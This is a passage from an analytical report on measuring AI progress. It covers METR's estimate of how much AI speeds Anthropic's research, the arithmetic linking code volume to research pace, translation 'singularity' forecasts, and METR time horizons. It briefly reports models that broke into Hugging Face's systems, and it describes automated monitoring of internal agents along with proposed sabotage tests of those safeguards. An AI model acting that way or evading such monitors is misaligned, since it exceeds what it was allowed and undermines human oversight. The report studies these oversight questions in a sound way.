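Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Drawing also on the interviews and internal records, METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. This range should be wider than the confidence interval, which reflects scatter in the scores but not the risk that the index measures the wrong thing.

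The result depends heavily on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three that finished training between July and October. Zvi points out that the released models alone could still be explained by a single jump, with Claude Mythos in the spring, and no lasting change of pace. Progress should have returned to its old slope after a single jump, but the unreleased models stayed on the steeper one. Adding them raised the estimate from 1.7, which Anthropic had published with Claude Haiku 5.5, to 1.9.

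METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. The 80% is a share of the increase in pace, so if the pace had doubled, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its original pace without AI. AI would then be making its progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2).

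That distinction partly resolves an apparent contradiction between METR and Anthropic. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in an August risk report that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research. Anthropic was comparing its speed with what it would have been without AI, whereas METR compared it with Anthropic's past speed. But KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also reviewed the August report and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration".

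### What could be wrong with the estimate

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints the reply of Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would help others go faster too. That worry is reasonable, but the redactions still leave the public relying on METR's judgement for the most important step, which is explaining why progress sped up.

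McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks, including where the company stands under its safety policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

The index may also exaggerate progress because it concentrates on tasks with easily checked answers, such as code that must pass tests, and developers can train models intensively on these tasks. Code that passes tests also isn't necessarily useful. In a study summarised in METR's *Notes*, the maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests. Progress on vaguer work, such as choosing a research direction, could be much slower than the index indicates.

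Alternatively, Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow during the comparison period. If its normal pace were 25% higher than the one METR used, the 1.9 would fall to about 1.5, which would still be an acceleration.

Other errors would make the estimate too low. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German version of METR's summary, mentions signs that some growth rates have recently risen again and cases where gains on the index understated gains in practical use. METR's staff had also expected less acceleration than they found. They thought a marked acceleration would be surprising because research gets harder as it advances and depends on computing power. Their expectations are therefore less likely to have inflated the estimate.

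### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

Most claims about self-improving AI rely on figures that are easy to collect, and code is the easiest thing to count. By mid-2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its main software, according to Tom's Hardware. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of 50% of new code for Google. These shares can rise without any research finishing sooner, for instance if engineers spend as long checking Claude's code as they used to spend writing their own. They also stop being informative as they approach 100%.

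The amount of code has no such ceiling. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The figure is also hard to reconcile with the 80%. If output rose eightfold and people still wrote a fifth of it, each of them would be writing 1.6 times as much code without AI as before. For people to be writing no more than before, AI's share would have to be at least 87.5%.

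Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much more research the extra code represents. Research requires code, but it also requires thinking, planning experiments and talking to colleagues. A standard economic formula for combining two such inputs gives:

researcher uplift = M^β

M is the factor by which the amount of code grew, and β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. If M is 8 and β is one half, the uplift is √8, or about 2.8. On this estimate, producing eight times the code has the same effect as having every researcher do everything 2.8 times as fast.

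The answer depends a lot on β. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of the values people said were reasonable. The uplift would be exactly 2 if researchers had spent a third of their time coding, and about 4.3 if they had spent 70%.

The uplift depends much less on how easily code can replace other work. If code is a poor substitute, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, researchers shift their time to whatever AI doesn't speed up and spend only 17% of it on coding. To produce eight times the code in that time, they must be coding about 23 times as fast, which gives an uplift of 2.75. If code is a good substitute, with an elasticity of 3, they spend 95% of their time coding but do it only 4.2 times as fast, which gives an uplift of 3.07. Because the total amount of code is known, spending less time on coding implies coding faster, and the two effects on the uplift nearly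 cancel out.

In the extreme case, every piece of research might need code and other work in fixed proportions. Researchers who spent half their time coding would then have no reason to write more than twice as much code, however fast AI made them. Kwa concludes that an eightfold increase in code rules this out, but this assumes that researchers divide their time to get the most research done. Someone who doubts that code is so useful could instead conclude that researchers are writing a lot of code their research doesn't need.

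There are good reasons to suspect this. AI tends to use more lines for the same function. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a central estimate of 1.83. Writing code with AI can also be fun, and people ask it for things they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another.

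Kwa's colleague Nate Rush thinks these problems could invalidate the argument. Rush suggests that if AI's code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times. Kwa's partial answer is that longer code can explain little of the recent growth, because AI already wrote most of the code at the end of 2025. Output per person was then 2.5 times the old level, and it rose to 5.8 and 8 times in the next two quarters. Low-value code could explain more of that growth, because people have less reason to avoid it as code becomes easier to produce.

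Faster researchers don't speed up progress by the same factor, because they still need computing power for experiments. Kwa cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

overall pace = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

The table applies both formulas, with β at one half and no extra computing power.

| Assumption | Increase in useful code | Researcher uplift | Overall pace |
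|---|---|---|---|
| Every line counts | 8 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| AI uses 1.83 times as many lines | 4.4 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Rush's guesses | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5, which would make overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. This matches the effect of AI implied by METR's November figures. The agreement is mildly encouraging, but β and the exponents are rough guesses, and Kwa used data from the spring while METR's estimate is for October. Kwa also left out any help AI gives with work other than coding, and including it would raise the figure.

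### Staff reports and the 26% estimate

Employees give much higher estimates. In informal Slack polls, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Under Greenblatt's formula, a true twelvefold productivity gain would make overall progress about 3.9 times as fast, well above METR's range.

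METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster to the same degree. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, even an earlier claim that AI made staff four times as productive would, if taken literally, mean that Anthropic would do just as well without AI if every technical employee got four hours of work done in each hour, including in meetings and while thinking. Redwood Research thought this very unlikely. Staff may be remembering the tasks on which AI helped most, or counting the hours a job would have taken by hand even when they would never have done it that way.

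Formal surveys can have similar problems. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. In an earlier METR trial, software developers thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. The doubling of reported productivity within a few months might still reflect a real increase if staff exaggerated by about the same amount both times.

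In September, Anthropic tried to measure AI's role from records of work instead. It estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which Epoch developed and which runs from AL0, for work without AI, to AL5, for work that AI does entirely by itself:

- **AL3, "collaborates":** AI does large parts of a task under a person's close direction.
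- **AL4, "leads":** AI completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises.
- **AL5, fully autonomous:** AI finds a problem, works out what to do, then builds, tests and deploys the solution without a person.

More than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, but Claude had not reached AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured. The rise from 1% to 26% probably looks more sudden than it was. A task that people supervise a little less closely can move into the next level and count in full towards it, even if the AI has improved only slightly.

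The 26% figure also doesn't measure speed. If people spent no time on 26% of their old work and did the rest as before, they would finish only about 1.35 times as fast. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard method for making such estimates and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky.

Other companies have provided less evidence to compare with this. OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028, but that is a target, not a measurement of current speed. Google's 50% has the same weakness as Anthropic's code figures. METR's result applies to only one company, whose rivals may have sped up more or less.

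### Measurements that would settle it

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and what follows from it. They argue for using several together, since each has its own blind spots. Four would help most with the question of speed:

- **Efficiency:** how much less computing power developers need each year to reach the same score.
- **Researchers' time:** how many hours people spend on coding, planning, checking and other work, recorded by software.
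- **Comparative trials:** how well people, AI systems and mixed teams each do on the same research tasks.
- **Spending:** how much of the research budget goes on computing power instead of staff.

Efficiency is the measure closest to what theories of a software explosion require, because it excludes gains that come just from using more computers. If its yearly rate of improvement doubled and stayed at that rate, software progress would have accelerated. But human researchers could also cause this, so efficiency alone can't establish that AI was responsible.

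Records of researchers' time would fill the largest gap in Kwa's calculation. They would show what share of their time researchers spend coding now and, if a company's records go back far enough, what share they spent before AI. A share of 17% today would suggest that code is a poor substitute for other work, while 95% would suggest that it is a good one. A survey would cost less, but people's memories of how they spend their time are less reliable than records.

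Trials are the best way to find out whether AI causes the improvement. They are expensive because they require expert researchers, and participants' skills vary so much that results from different years are hard to compare. Short trials also leave out much of what makes real research difficult, such as vague aims and projects that depend on one another. The share of spending that goes to computers is easier to track, but an increase is harder to interpret, since a company might just be training larger models.

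The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes one of Anthropic's tests, in which Claude had to choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. It succeeded 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This test is more relevant to self-improvement than the amount of code Claude writes, because choosing what to try next is a large part of research. However, it used moments that people found difficult, so it may understate how well researchers usually choose.

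### Who directs the work

METR's finding counts against the view that AI progress can speed up only if companies increase computing power faster and faster. It does not establish that an intelligence explosion has begun, which would require a growth exponent above 1. Anthropic's pace could also have doubled because of one very useful set of tools, and progress would then continue at the new, steady rate. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

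For now, the way Anthropic works fits the collaboration scenario better than the dominance scenario. Its staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, not by contributing entirely on its own. This is close to Engelbart's plan to start with better tools for programmers. People can also still interrupt the process. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after discovering that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

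The trend is less favourable to collaboration. METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Licklider expected people to keep judging results and deciding what to try, but Claude is getting better at choosing next steps, which suggests that people may not keep this role.

People also see very little of what AI does on their behalf. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Its research and engineering agents made more than a billion decisions that month. An automated monitor checked their actions beforehand and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reached a person.

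If few cases reach people, the agents could be doing little wrong, or the monitors could be missing too much. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest testing this by telling an AI to sabotage research in a controlled setting and counting how often the company's safeguards catch it. They also suggest that companies record how AI contributes to major decisions, such as which research to pursue and when to release a model, and list what AI may do without a person's approval. If AI gained influence over those decisions while people reviewed them less, Anthropic would be moving towards the dominance scenario, even if its staff still formally approved every new model.

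## Translation and speech translation at human level

Anyone who knows two languages can judge a translation, while few people outside Anthropic can check the evidence behind METR's estimate. Machine translation also has one of the longest records in AI, going back to the 1950s. In 2022 the Italian company Translated used part of that record to estimate when the singularity would arrive.

### Why people treat translation as a test of intelligence

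The philosopher and linguist Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, argued that machines would not translate as well as people in the foreseeable future, because translation requires knowledge of the world. His example is the sentence "The box was in the pen," about a boy who has been looking for his toy box. Readers know that the pen is a playpen because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. The neighbouring words don't determine which kind of pen is meant, since "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen" contain the same words but refer to different kinds.

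Bar-Hillel's colleagues suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge. He called this "utterly chimerical", because the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five and fewer than nine. People work out such facts when they need them, and in 1960 nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

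Bar-Hillel was wrong about what programs could ever do. Today's language models learn a great deal about toy boxes and playpens from text, without anyone writing an encyclopedia for them. His own example sentence is no longer a good test, since linguists have quoted it for decades and the models have almost certainly seen it. But he also made the more modest prediction that, as long as difficult sentences turn up occasionally, anyone who wants human-quality translation will need a *post-editor*, a person who corrects the machine's draft. He warned against the "80% fallacy" of assuming that the last fifth of a problem takes only a fifth of the work.

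Computer scientists call a problem *AI-complete* if solving it would require general intelligence. *The march towards AI singularity and why it matters*, an article from Translated's research centre, Imminent, argues that translation is AI-complete and that progress in translation is therefore a good proxy for progress towards AGI.

Calling translation "AI-complete" is a guess about what the task requires. The term imitates "NP-complete" from the theory of computation, where a fast way to solve one NP-complete problem can provably be converted into a fast way to solve all the others. Nobody knows how to convert a good translator into a good physicist. A machine might also learn from billions of examples what a person would have to reason out, and then be unable to use that knowledge for anything else.

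### Early claims of human parity

*Human parity* means that judges cannot reliably rank human work above machine work on a stated test. The strength of a parity claim depends on the test. Imminent complains that Google based its 2016 claim of near-human translation on a few hundred news sentences and judges who were not professional translators.

Parity with human translators is easier to claim when the test is small. Suppose judges prefer the human translation for 55% of sentences and the machine translation for the rest. With 200 sentences, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so the human lead is not statistically significant and a developer could announce parity. With 2,000 sentences, the standard error falls to about 1.1 points, and the same lead is clearly significant.

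In 2018, Microsoft announced that its system had matched human translators on Chinese news translated into English. Samuel Läubli and colleagues then asked professional translators to compare Microsoft's output with human translations. The translators had no clear preference on accuracy when they saw one sentence at a time, but they preferred the human versions when they saw whole articles. Some errors are visible only across sentences, such as when a machine translates the same name in two different ways that are each acceptable alone. Antonio Toral and colleagues also found that about half of the Chinese test text was originally written in English, and that human translators were still better on text originally written in Chinese.

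### How Translated measured progress

Translated avoided small tests by timing professionals at work. *Time to Edit* (TTE) is how long a translator spends checking and correcting a machine's draft:

TTE = seconds spent on a segment ÷ number of words in the original segment

A segment is usually a sentence. If a translator spends 40 seconds on a 20-word sentence, its TTE is 2 seconds per word.

Translated's *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* uses more than 2 billion edits by 136,000 high-performing freelancers. They worked in Matecat, a program that suggests a machine translation of each sentence and records how long the translator spends on it. The translators could choose which engine to use. The early data come from Google's systems, but after 2018 almost all the translators switched to Translated's own ModernMT, which learns from their corrections.

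The company counted only finished, high-quality jobs into six languages with plenty of training data: English, French, German, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. It used only sentences with no match in a store of earlier translations, and then removed several kinds of work:

- Sentences that the translator did not edit.
- Sentences that took more than 10 seconds per word, which suggested an interruption or unusual difficulty.
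- Conversions between varieties of one language, such as British and American English.
- Jobs for large customers, whose specially adapted systems did far better than average.

Translated set the end point at 1 second per word, the time a top professional takes to check a colleague's translation that needs no changes. The company calls this point "singularity". The company's chief executive, Marco Trombetti, used the narrower term "language singularity" in MultiLingual's interview *The approaching singularity*. This milestone is a form of human parity and does not involve the superhuman minds in Vinge's definition.

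### Extending the line

The average TTE was about 3.5 seconds in 2015 and 2 seconds in 2022, according to TNW's *AI translation firm unveils 'world-first' timeline to singularity* (2023). Between those years it fell in what Translated described as a surprisingly straight line. The forecast takes two steps:

(3.5 − 2) ÷ 7 years ≈ 0.21 seconds per year

(2 − 1) ÷ 0.21 ≈ 4.7 years

MultiLingual dates Trombetti's first presentation of the data to September 2022, so the trend line would reach 1 second in the first half of 2027. MultiLingual's *Research from Translated projects that MT is nearing human-like levels of performance* gives 2027 or 2028 but describes the fall as little more than a tenth of a second a year. At a tenth of a second a year, a drop from 2 seconds to 1 would take ten years. The article's figures, about 3 seconds in 2017 and just over 2 in 2022, imply nearly twice that rate.

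Trombetti limited the forecast to the ten or so biggest languages and to texts of average complexity. He told TNW that machines had already reached human level in some specialised fields but might never do so for some rare languages.

The straight line also cannot continue indefinitely, because it would reach zero in early 2032, when translators would be checking text without spending any time reading it. Translated's forecast only needs the line to hold until 1 second, but times that approach a floor usually fall more and more slowly. *The path to signularity is not linear*, by another language company, Logrus Global, made this objection and predicted that the curve would flatten because each halving of an AI system's errors requires far more resources than the last.

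In 2015 translators spent 2.5 seconds per word above the 1-second floor, and in 2022 they spent 1 second above it. If this excess shrinks by the same percentage each year, it halves about every 5.3 years. The table compares the two assumptions.

| Year | Straight line, seconds per word | Flattening curve, seconds per word |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 2017 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| 2022 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
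| 2027 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 2032 | Below zero | 1.3 |

MultiLingual's figure of around 3 seconds in 2017 fits both the straight line and the flattening curve. Translated's full data may well favour the straight line up to 2022, but the two forecasts differ mainly after 2022. On the flattening curve, translators would need 1.1 seconds around 2040 and would never quite reach 1 second.

Translated suggested that each equal gain takes exponentially more resources than the one before, and that the line had stayed straight because the industry kept supplying them through more computing power, more data and more efficient algorithms. If so, the line would bend as soon as those resources stopped growing fast enough, which is another reason for doubt. Sceptics of an intelligence explosion make a similar argument about diminishing returns.

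### What Time to Edit misses

Dropping unedited sentences is a more serious problem than the choice of curve. These sentences are the best evidence that a machine is approaching the point where no sentence needs editing, though Translated says they provide no information about editing time. In the following invented example, all sentences are the same length, and a new system translates all the moderately difficult ones perfectly.

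| | Need no edit, 1 second per word | Need a small edit, 2 seconds | Need a large edit, 4 seconds | Average of all sentences | Average of edited sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 50 | 25 | 25 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| New system | 75 | 0 | 25 | 1.75 | 4.0 |

The new system is clearly better, yet the average for edited sentences rises from 3 seconds to 4. With Translated's filter, TTE could level off or even rise because easy sentences no longer needed editing. The 10-second limit may also make progress look slower than it was, because it removes some of the worst translations, which were probably more common in the early years.

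Editing time also doesn't reflect how much harm an error would do. Realtid's *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*, a Swedish article from 2026, describes a medical text in which an AI had changed the symbol for "micro" to "milli", making a dose a thousand times too high. An editor can correct that in a second and spends even less time if they overlook it, so missed errors make the machine look better.

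Trombetti thinks translation is a strict test because errors are obvious. In a talk summarised in Scaleway's *Insights from ai-PULSE 2025*, he joked that a translation with a small hallucination will "make everyone laugh". The medical translator who found the wrong dose disagrees, because AI now writes so naturally that its mistakes are harder to see. Translated's *What Changes for Translators When AI Handles the First Draft* also warns of this "fluency trap". The company's best protection against it is a separate count of errors left in finished work, which it says hardly changed over the years it measured.

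Translated also has a commercial interest in the result. Its announcement, Translated (2022), forecast that the singularity would bring ten times as many requests for professional translation and at least a hundred times as much demand for machine translation. Futurism pointed out that a translation company would naturally look for the singularity in its own area of AI. The measurements may still be accurate, but outsiders would need the yearly data, including the unedited sentences, to test them properly.

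### What happened after 2022

Translated's later announcements measure progress by errors per thousand words instead. In 2022 the company said typical machine output had about 50, which fell to 10 after a top translator reviewed it and to 5 after a second review. Translated's *The Power of Languages* (2024) reports 2.4 for a new system called Lara. Taken at face value, these figures mean Lara alone made fewer errors in 2024 than remained in typical machine output after two professional reviews in 2022.

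The two figures probably come from different kinds of text. Translated's *A Comprehensive Assessment of Lara's Translation Capabilities* says the company counts Lara's errors in chats, customer reviews and product descriptions. It also reports a harder test in which Lara and its rivals translated 300 English sentences about tourism, finance and technology into nine languages. Three professionals checked each translation without knowing which system had produced it. For 65% of Lara's translations, at least two of the three considered the result fit for professional use, compared with 54% to 58% for Google Translate, DeepL and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

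The 65% acceptance rate is hard to reconcile with 2.4 errors per thousand words. At that error rate, only about one 20-word sentence in 21 would contain a mistake, but the professionals rejected more than a third. Either the business texts were much harder, or professionals reject many sentences for reasons other than outright errors.

In December 2025 Trombetti said that improvement in translation had slowed for the first time since 2010. Editing times had levelled off, and he now expected them to reach the end point in the early 2030s. He did not blame a shortage of data or computing power. According to Scaleway, he named three weaknesses in the design of current language models:

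- They cut text into fragments before processing it, which introduces ambiguity.
- They cannot reason and produce their output at the same time.
- They learn only from what people have already written.

Trombetti may be right about the design. The company had already planned to use 20 million GPU hours in 2025, up from 1.2 million for the first Lara, and if it did, a seventeenfold increase in computing did not keep the trend linear. But he was also presenting DVPS, a project to build a model without these weaknesses. The slowdown could also have come from translators nearing their maximum reading speed, or from the filter that leaves only difficult sentences in the sample.

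Seven months later the company was more optimistic. Translated's *Introducing Lara 3* (2026) describes a model that learns by producing several versions of a sentence and getting feedback from an automatic judge, which the company built from the work of professional reviewers. This is meant to overcome the third weakness on Trombetti's list. Translated calls Lara 3 the largest improvement between two generations of Lara. In the company's blind human tests on texts from a public 2025 competition, Lara 3 narrowly beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A version that reasons before answering makes almost half as many errors, so the standard version evidently still makes errors that matter.

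Many news reports missed these developments. Protothema's *Humanity may reach Singularity within just 7 years, trend shows* (2023), which repeats a Popular Mechanics story, points to about 2030. OKDIARIO's *This singularity could arrive in just four years* (March 2026) also points to 2030, but presents the 2022 figure of 2 seconds per word as current. If translators had still needed 2 seconds per word in March 2026, there would have been no progress for more than three years, and the forecast would have failed, because its straight-line trend required about 1.3 seconds by then.

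The translators were correcting written text, although Protothema and Sciencing's *We Have No Idea What Happens After Technological Singularity* described the measure as a test of translating speech. Some of the text was transcribed speech, which may explain the confusion, but no machine had to process audio or translate in real time.

### Public competitions

Developers can compare their systems at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. The titles of the organisers' reports, listed in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), give an idea of how the field has changed. In 2023 large language models were "here but not quite there yet". In 2024 translation was "not solved yet", and in 2025 it was "time to stop evaluating on easy test sets". The organisers keep making the tests harder, so a system's scores from different years can't be compared directly.

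*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry in a competition with 23 translation directions. The entry illustrates how much translation systems now rely on AI at every step. A language model translates a passage and revises it repeatedly to produce a pool of candidates. Other models then compare the candidates in pairs, and the system selects the one with the most votes.

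AI is also increasingly used to evaluate translations. *North Small Translate* (2026), which presents a translation model from the company Cohere, cites evidence that older automatic scores no longer agree well with human judgement and that the best language models do better. Cohere therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol to grade accuracy and fluency. This makes large tests affordable, but a model may give higher scores to text that resembles its own.

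*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports how FACET, an AI judge, ranked the entries in the 2026 competition, including some by people. Machine drafts corrected by people came first or second in every language pair they were entered in, with an average rank of 1.3, while translations people wrote from scratch had an average rank of 13.3, behind many machine translations.

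If human judges agree with FACET, a person working with a machine still does better than either alone, as the collaboration scenario predicts, and people are now more useful editing machine drafts than translating from scratch. But FACET may give higher scores to translations that stay close to the structure of the original, as corrected machine drafts tend to, and lower scores to the freer translations people write from scratch. The paper acknowledges that only human judgements can separate these explanations. The two kinds of human entry also covered partly different languages, so their average ranks are not strictly comparable.

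### Translating speech

A speech translator has to handle accents, background noise and half-finished sentences quickly. Engineers build such systems in two ways. In a *cascade*, one program turns speech into text, another translates the text, and a third reads the translation aloud. A *direct* system uses a single model to turn speech in one language into speech in another.

Cascades, which chain separate programs for speech recognition, translation and speech synthesis, have plentiful training data for each step, and an engineer can read the intermediate text to find out what went wrong. But mistakes accumulate. If each of the three programs handles 95% of sentences correctly, and they fail independently, only about 86% of sentences come through intact. Plain text also loses information. "You're leaving" can be a statement or a question depending on the speaker's tone, and the transcript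 may not show which it was.

A direct system can use the speaker's tone and imitate their voice. It also does not have to wait for one program to finish before the next begins. Its main disadvantage is that recordings of the same sentences spoken in two languages are much scarcer than written translations.

Both designs face a choice between speed and accuracy, which is easiest to see in German. "Sie hat den Vertrag gestern nach langer Diskussion abgelehnt" means "She rejected the contract yesterday after a long discussion", but "abgelehnt" ("rejected") comes last. At 150 words per minute, the speaker reaches it 2.8 seconds after "hat". An interpreter who starts immediately has to guess whether she rejected the contract or signed it.

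A simple rule is to stay a fixed number of words behind the speaker. Staying three words behind at this speed causes a delay of about 1.2 seconds, but the system must then choose the English verb after receiving only "Sie hat den Vertrag". To receive the verb first, it would have to stay eight words behind, a delay of 3.2 seconds throughout the speech. Better systems continually check whether they have received enough words to translate. A wrong guess can be corrected in captions, but not in speech that the audience has already heard.

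Accuracy claims about live speech translation mean little unless the delay is also reported. IWSLT, an annual conference on spoken-language translation, addresses this by comparing live systems within set limits on delay.

In July 2025, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, reported the accuracy and delay of Seed LiveInterpret 2.0, a direct speech translation system for Chinese and English. Human interpreters judged more than 70% of its output correct in complex situations. It spoke about 3 seconds behind the speaker, compared with nearly 10 seconds for earlier systems. Professional interpreters also work a few seconds behind, so its delay is close to theirs.

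The 70% is harder to judge because interpreters marked the machine's work but were not tested against it. People interpreting live also leave things out, especially when the speaker is fast, and would not score 100% either. A fair comparison would give interpreters and machines the same speeches and the same time to prepare, and judges would mark both without knowing which was which. The speeches should also be long, because fatigue affects conference interpreters, who usually take turns, but not machines.

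A machine that won such a contest might still be a worse interpreter in a clinic. Rodríguez Vicente and Vieira (2026), in *AI translators are getting more fluent*, accept that speech apps can be fast and fluent but point out that fluency does not guarantee that people will understand one another. An interpreter can notice that a patient is nodding without understanding and ask the doctor to explain again. A test that compares the original speech with its translation does not measure this.

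### What AI researchers expected

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 AI researchers about when machines would reach various milestones. The median forecast for translation was 2024. To reach that milestone, a machine only had to translate most kinds of text in popular languages about as well as a bilingual person with no training in translation. For those languages the forecast looks about right. In a test by the translation company Translated, professionals considered more than half of the machine translations fit for professional use by the end of 2024, which is a higher standard than the survey's.

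Two other survey questions asked about machines learning new languages. Researchers expected AI to be able to translate speech in an unfamiliar language by about 2026, after learning only from subtitled films. They expected it to take until about 2033 for AI to match a team of experts at translating a newly discovered language, using a single document that also exists in a known language. These tasks test general intelligence better than translating French or German does, because a machine can't rely on billions of existing examples.

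The same researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061, 37 years after they expected competent machine translation. Most of them therefore can't have thought that a machine able to translate would be close to AGI. This contradicts Translated's statement that many AI researchers see translation as the closest thing to AGI.

### What parity in translation would show

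A machine that only translates could reach human parity and still be no closer to running a laboratory than a chess program is. The 2026 results are more interesting because two general-purpose models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, almost matched the specialised Lara 3 in Translated's own tests. This is evidence of generality, but it comes from the range of tasks these models can do, and translation is only one of them.

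Translation also leaves untested many of the abilities a singularity would require. A translator doesn't have to decide what to say and can finish most sentences in under a minute, so the task doesn't show whether an AI can pursue a project for weeks, which is closer to what time horizons measure. Better translation also does little to speed up AI research, so reaching 1 second per word would hardly change the odds of an intelligence explosion.

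Translated's measure fits the collaboration scenario in one respect, because a person still checks the translation at its end point. Checking 1,000 words takes about 33 minutes at 2 seconds per word and 17 minutes at 1 second. Like Licklider, the company calls this collaboration between people and machines a symbiosis, and it promised in its 2022 announcement that machines would never replace humans.

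But a customer can save the remaining 17 minutes by skipping the check. John Zimmerman, whose organisation has used AI to translate more than 10,000 Wikipedia articles, says this is tempting throughout the industry but advises against it for encyclopedias. In a study of 119 articles, his translators changed 27% of the AI's text before publishing it, and three-quarters of their corrections fixed errors the AI had introduced. Between 5% and 6% of the errors changed the meaning. Bar-Hillel's post-editor still had a lot to do, and the work took 1,068 hours, or about nine hours per article.

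Most machine translation never reaches an editor. Google Translate handles about a trillion words a month, according to Realtid. Even at 1 second per word, checking them all would take about 1.7 million people working full time. Users accept unchecked translations because most of the words matter little, and the people who wrote them still decided what to say. The risk of a gradual loss of control is greater if customers stop paying for checks where mistakes matter, as they might with contracts, medical instructions or court documents.

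## The length and speed of tasks AI can do

Time to Edit measures how long people spend correcting a machine's work. The most widely quoted indicator of AI progress, the *time horizon*, uses human time to measure how hard a task is. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert needs. An AI with a two-hour time horizon might finish a two-hour task in twenty minutes. "Task speed" can therefore mean either how long a task an AI can complete or how quickly it completes it, and each needs its own evidence.

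### How METR measures task length

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon for METR, the nonprofit that later studied Anthropic. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current procedure:

1. Skilled contractors, with about five years of relevant experience on average, attempt each task as fast as they can. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
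2. AI agents attempt the same tasks, six times each, and a program marks each attempt.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict an agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

METR first gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Those two points fix the whole curve, which has this form:

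odds of success = (50% horizon ÷ task length)^b

An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so 4 = (289 ÷ 27)^b, which makes b about 0.58. For an 8-hour (480-minute) task, the odds are (289 ÷ 480)^0.58, or about 0.74 to 1, which is a 43% chance.

| Time a human expert needs | Opus 4.5's predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
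| 16 hours | 33% |

The success rate falls so gradually as tasks get longer that the time horizon does not sharply separate the tasks a model can do from those it can't. Opus 4.5 should fail a fifth of the tasks that take a person 27 minutes and finish a third of those that take two working days.

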